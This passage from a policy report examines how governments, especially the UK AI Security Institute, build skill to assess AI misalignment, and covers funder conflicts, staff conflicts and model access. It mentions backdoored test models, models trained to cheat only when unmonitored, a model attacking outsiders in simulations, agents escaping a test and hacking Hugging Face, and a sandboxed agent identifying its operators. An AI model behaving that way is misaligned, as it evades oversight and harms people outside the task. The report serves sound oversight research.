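Even so, the regulator struggles with new technology. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Discussion Draft 2023 NRC Reform Recommendations* (2023) lists difficulty in hiring, training and keeping qualified staff as a barrier to licensing advanced reactors. The Alliance promotes those reactors and wants quicker decisions, so it has reason to find fault. But the complaint is plausible, because an official who has spent 20 years on water-cooled reactors still has a lot to learn about one cooled by molten salt. The NRC's research office treats preparation for new designs as a separate task (NRC, 2021).

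A government could copy some of this for AI without waiting for new laws. It could keep its own versions of important tests and try to reproduce a company's results, hold standing agreements with a few laboratories, and pay developers' researchers, if the developers agree, to teach government staff using real cases.

Other parts would be much harder to copy. Nuclear engineers can calculate how heat moves through a fuel rod and check the result by experiment, and they have long had agreed temperature limits. Nobody has an equivalent theory or limit for deception in a language model. The Commission can deny a licence to a company that refuses to answer its questions, but AISI has no such power over AI companies. The Commission has also had five decades of continuous funding to build up its codes and staff. Reactors run for decades, so an analysis stays useful for years, while an AI model may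 be out of date in months.

### Which features went with lasting skill

| Programme | Who can test more than before? | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, 2020 to 2024 | NIST staff and partner laboratories, who can build backdoored models and score detectors | Good for the years of the programme, thin afterwards |
| Safeguarded AI, £59 million | Engineers who verify software, if the tools work | Little so far |
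| Canada's programme, C$27 million to 2029 | Outside researchers, such as those at the Vector Institute | Some for researchers, unclear for officials |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, since the 1970s | The regulator's own staff, with national laboratories | Good, though it struggles to staff reviews of new designs |

Public employees learned the most where they did part of the technical work themselves. NIST's testers had to build the models, and the nuclear regulator's staff maintain codes and check companies' calculations. In Canada and at ARIA, most of the technical work and learning happens outside government.

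It also seems to matter whether anyone has to keep using the skill. The nuclear regulator must still decide licence applications after a research project ends. NIST's testers also had to keep using their skills while the rounds continued, because each round required new models and new scores. When TrojAI ended, no agency appears to have had the job of scanning models for backdoors, and methods in this field go out of date quickly when nobody uses them.

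Four cases are too few to prove any of this. Only the nuclear regulator shows clear evidence of lasting skill, and it combines staff who do research, contracts that include training, legal power and long-term funding, so there is no way to tell which mattered most. Two of the other programmes are too young to judge. The skill may also come before the programme. NIST had long experience of measurement and testing before TrojAI, and perhaps only an agency that is already skilled can run a programme like that. A fairer comparison would include regulators that paid for research for years and learned little from it, but such failures are rarely well documented.

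TrojAI offers a design that AISI could try on a small scale. AISI researchers could train models with hidden faults, such as a tendency to cheat only when no monitor is running, and ask grantees to submit methods for finding them. AISI would run those methods on models the grantees had never seen. Even if every method failed, AISI staff would gain practice in judging such tests. The Tübingen project already plans to publish recipes for training suitable models.

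The work would take a lot of resources. TrojAI's testers were left with 28,235 models that were surplus or not good enough to use, more than they put into the rounds. TrojAI's final report lists 11 authors from NIST alone, whereas AISI's two misalignment studies had five and six.

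## Are outside researchers independent enough, and do they see enough, to help assess?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) all helped pay for AISI's grants. If AISI asked its grantees to look for hidden faults in models, as TrojAI's testers asked their research teams, the results would soon matter to those companies. Grantees may also be unable to examine the models that officials most need to assess. Government staff and contractors have similar problems with independence and access.

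### What the companies paid and what they could influence

OpenAI's £5.6 million and AWS's computing credits, worth up to £5 million, make up about 39% of the Alignment Project's £27 million, if that total includes all of the credits. The Project lists Anthropic and Microsoft as backers but gives no amount for either.

The dates support OpenAI's statement that its money did not influence the selection. AISI had published its research agenda and shortlisted proposals before OpenAI announced its gift in February 2026. Renaissance Philanthropy, another backer, helps administer the money.

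Anthropic and AWS joined before applications opened, and each funder could score proposals by its own criteria. Beyond a general requirement to consider conflicts of interest, AISI published no rule for a company that receives a proposal about its own models, and The Alignment Project's *Application Guidance* does not mention the problem. If a team had proposed to show that Anthropic's monitors miss a certain kind of deception, Anthropic would have known better than almost anyone whether the experiment could work, but would also have had an obvious reason to hope that nobody ran it. There is no public evidence that either company scored proposals. AISI could address the conflict by letting companies comment on whether a proposal is feasible and leaving the scoring to others.

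Donors can also have influence without asking for it. AISI would probably need new pledges for a second round, so its staff might hesitate to embarrass a potential donor. Ministers value the support too. In Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, called the two companies' help "invaluable". The government also wants to use the companies' products. DSIT's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* covers both AI in public services and AISI's research with the company on security risks.

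So far there is little sign that the money has led to leniency. The Project's first known paper, by Baines and colleagues, found serious weaknesses in a training method that AI developers had proposed. In September 2026, seven months after OpenAI's gift, AISI published its finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulations. These cases are encouraging, but if an official had quietly softened a different finding, people outside government would probably never know.

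### ARIA's chair takes a job at Anthropic

A more direct conflict of interest arose at ARIA, which backs the Alignment Project alongside Anthropic. On 2 September 2026 ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, announced that he was joining Anthropic. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) describes his new job as managing director of international affairs, responsible for the company's dealings with governments outside North America. He intended to remain chair of ARIA while doing it.

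Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister that this created "a clear conflict of interest". In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what assessment the government had made and how it would protect ARIA's independence and commercially valuable information. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal, in which the person steps aside from the decisions it affects.

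Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September, saying he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that Onwurah still had questions. The same day, the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) asked ministers whether they would publish their assessment and review the rules on moves between senior public roles and technology companies.

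The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied to Onwurah on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and decided in August that he could stay. He would recuse himself from decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic, and would not use ARIA's information to the company's advantage. After Clifford resigned, McDonald let him remain until 6 November under further conditions. ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying these conditions, and could not agree any partnership with Anthropic in the meantime.

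McDonald asked officials to consider stronger procedures but did not directly say when recusal is not enough. Clifford's case suggests that it is not enough when the conflict covers too much of the job. Anthropic sells general-purpose models, so a large share of ARIA's decisions about AI could affect it. A chair could hardly do the job if he recused himself from all of them, but if he stepped aside only when Anthropic was mentioned, he would still take part in many decisions that mattered to the company. Under the later conditions, Clifford was asked to step aside where Anthropic might gain a "disproportionate benefit", which seems to let him help decide on anything that would benefit all AI companies equally.

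### Staff with past or future ties to companies

AISI's recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have friends at their old company or still own its shares. Selling the shares removes the financial interest, and declaring the friendships lets colleagues check the person's work more carefully. Recusal is more disruptive. If two people in a team of six had come from Anthropic, barring them from testing its models would remove the third of the team that knew those models best.

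Staff may also move to a company afterwards. Britain's Business Appointment Rules cover jobs that ministers and officials take after leaving government. In its *Advice Letter* (2025) on a former Downing Street chief of staff who was joining Anthropic, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments weighed the decisions he had made in office and the information and influence he might bring. When Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as Prime Minister, sought to become an adviser to Anthropic, the committee noted that he had not seen government information for 14 months. This made what he knew less useful, but it was hard to show that all of it was obsolete, according to the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*.

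After a gap of that length, most of what an AISI assessor knows about particular models would be out of date, since companies replace them within months. Knowledge of AISI's private tests might stay useful for longer. A company that hired someone who had written those tests could train its next model to pass them, even unintentionally, so AISI would need to replace its test scenarios when important staff left.

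A waiting period is less effective against an assessor who goes easy on a company in the hope of a job there. Many of AISI's staff are on two-year terms and have to think about their next job almost from the start. They can't recuse themselves from dealing with every possible employer. It would help to have a second person interpret the results and an outside group check them, as METR is doing for the July incident.

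### Contractors who also work for the companies

A contractor may depend on AI companies for most of its income. AISI worked with the firm Irregular on a study of how much computing power evaluators need for cyber tests. Irregular was the source of "misconfigurations" that led to AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a headline in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It therefore seems to have worked on tests for all three companies. This experience is useful to a government, but a firm with such clients might be reluctant to publish a damaging finding about one of them.

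A government could require bidders to disclose their clients and the share of income from each. It could also refuse to let a firm test the same model for both the government and the developer. But sometimes only one firm bids, as SaferAI did for the review of AISI's methods, and a strict rule might then leave the government with nobody to hire.

| Conflict | Would recusal be enough? | Would disclosure be enough? |
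|---|---|---|
| A company that funds grants receives a proposal about its own model | Yes, if others can judge the proposal | No, because its score would still count |
| An official used to work for the developer | Yes, but the team loses an expert | Often, if the official has sold any shares and colleagues check the work |
| An official may want to work for a developer later | No, because it could be any of them | No, because the official may not admit it |
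| A contractor also sells to the developer | Yes, if there is another supplier | Sometimes, if officials can check the test themselves |
| The chair of a public funder works for a developer | No, if many decisions affect the company | No |

### What an assessor needs to see

Even a fully independent researcher cannot assess a model without enough access to it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their results less rigorous. The paper is about testing for dangerous capabilities, and assessing misalignment often requires more access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

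An assessor needs access to the model, ideally before release, and may also need its full chain of thought, which is where AISI found Mythos 5's invalid arguments. Some methods, such as suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested, also require access to its internals. Incident records can also help because they show how a model behaved when the consequences were real, which a simulation can only approximate.

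| What the assessor needs | Grantee | Contractor | AISI employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before release | Not part of the advertised package | If the developer agrees | Often, but voluntary |
| Full chain of thought | For open models | If the developer agrees | For some companies' models, by agreement |
| Model internals | For open models | If the developer agrees | For open models; others by agreement |
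| Incident records | Published reports | Records of its own tests, and any that clients share | AISI's own records, and any that companies share |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers grantees cloud computing and credits for using models over the internet, while it promises its own employees "priority access to top models". AISI wrote in an earlier update that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it in-depth access, including to non-public tools, for its work on their safeguards. But its access varies by company, as it did in the sabotage study.

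Grantees can do a lot with open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose internals anyone can examine. In July 2026, UK AISI found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That lag may not matter much to someone developing a general method for finding deception, but it is a serious problem for an official who has to judge next month's model, because a new version may have a tendency that the previous one lacked.

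Incident records are probably the hardest for outsiders to obtain. In her September letter, Onwurah also asked what reporting requirements applied after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. That could produce better records, but a British assessor would still need the companies or the American government to share them.

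### Why security affects access

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access to their models. A stolen copy of a powerful model could be used without its safeguards, and someone with deep access might tamper with the original. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists intellectual property theft, manipulation of models and their use as weapons among the dangers. It also describes outside evaluators as invaluable, so it examines ways to make their access safer.

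Resolution expects the strongest models to stay out of general use long after developers build them. Companies may refuse to share these models with an outside group that has not invested heavily in security. Resolution's founders acknowledge that joining an AI company would have solved this problem, but they wanted to stay independent. They want a large organisation partly to spread the cost of security. If adequate security cost £1 million a year, a team of five would pay £200,000 per person, about the full cost of another researcher, while a staff of 60 would pay about £17,000 per person. A typical university group with an Alignment Project grant could not afford £1 million a year, since the average award was about £450,000 for the whole project.

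Government evaluators have security problems too. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it ran an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed-off environment. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The July incident was more serious, and a company that read about both would have reason to ask what AISI had changed before trusting it with a stronger model.

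### How AISI lost access in September 2026

Resolution also warned that a company might be unable to share a model because others also controlled who could have it. AISI met this problem in September. The American government had already restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. By July it was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

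Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. ITPro reported that Anthropic had not done this before, and that similar American organisations did get access. British officials worried about a wider "protectionist shift" among American companies. But a Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release a week earlier.

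On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and notes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the policy had applied to every new frontier model. If so, AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra either was an exception or followed an American test.

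The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption may have lasted longer for Anthropic's most powerful models, since 40 days passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal. AISI had obtained that model by 23 October, when it published results from 300 runs of it.

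The interruption would have affected a contractor who needed the same models for AISI's work. Most grantees would hardly have noticed, because they had no early access. AISI's staff could still test open-weight models and could use any new model on general release as ordinary customers, though without the deeper access they get by agreement.

A British law could require companies to share their models with AISI, which would make AISI less dependent on their goodwill. But if the American government forbade a company to share a model, the company could not obey both governments. Britain could then bar it from selling the model in the UK until AISI had tested it, which would put pressure on the company but would not give AISI access to the model.
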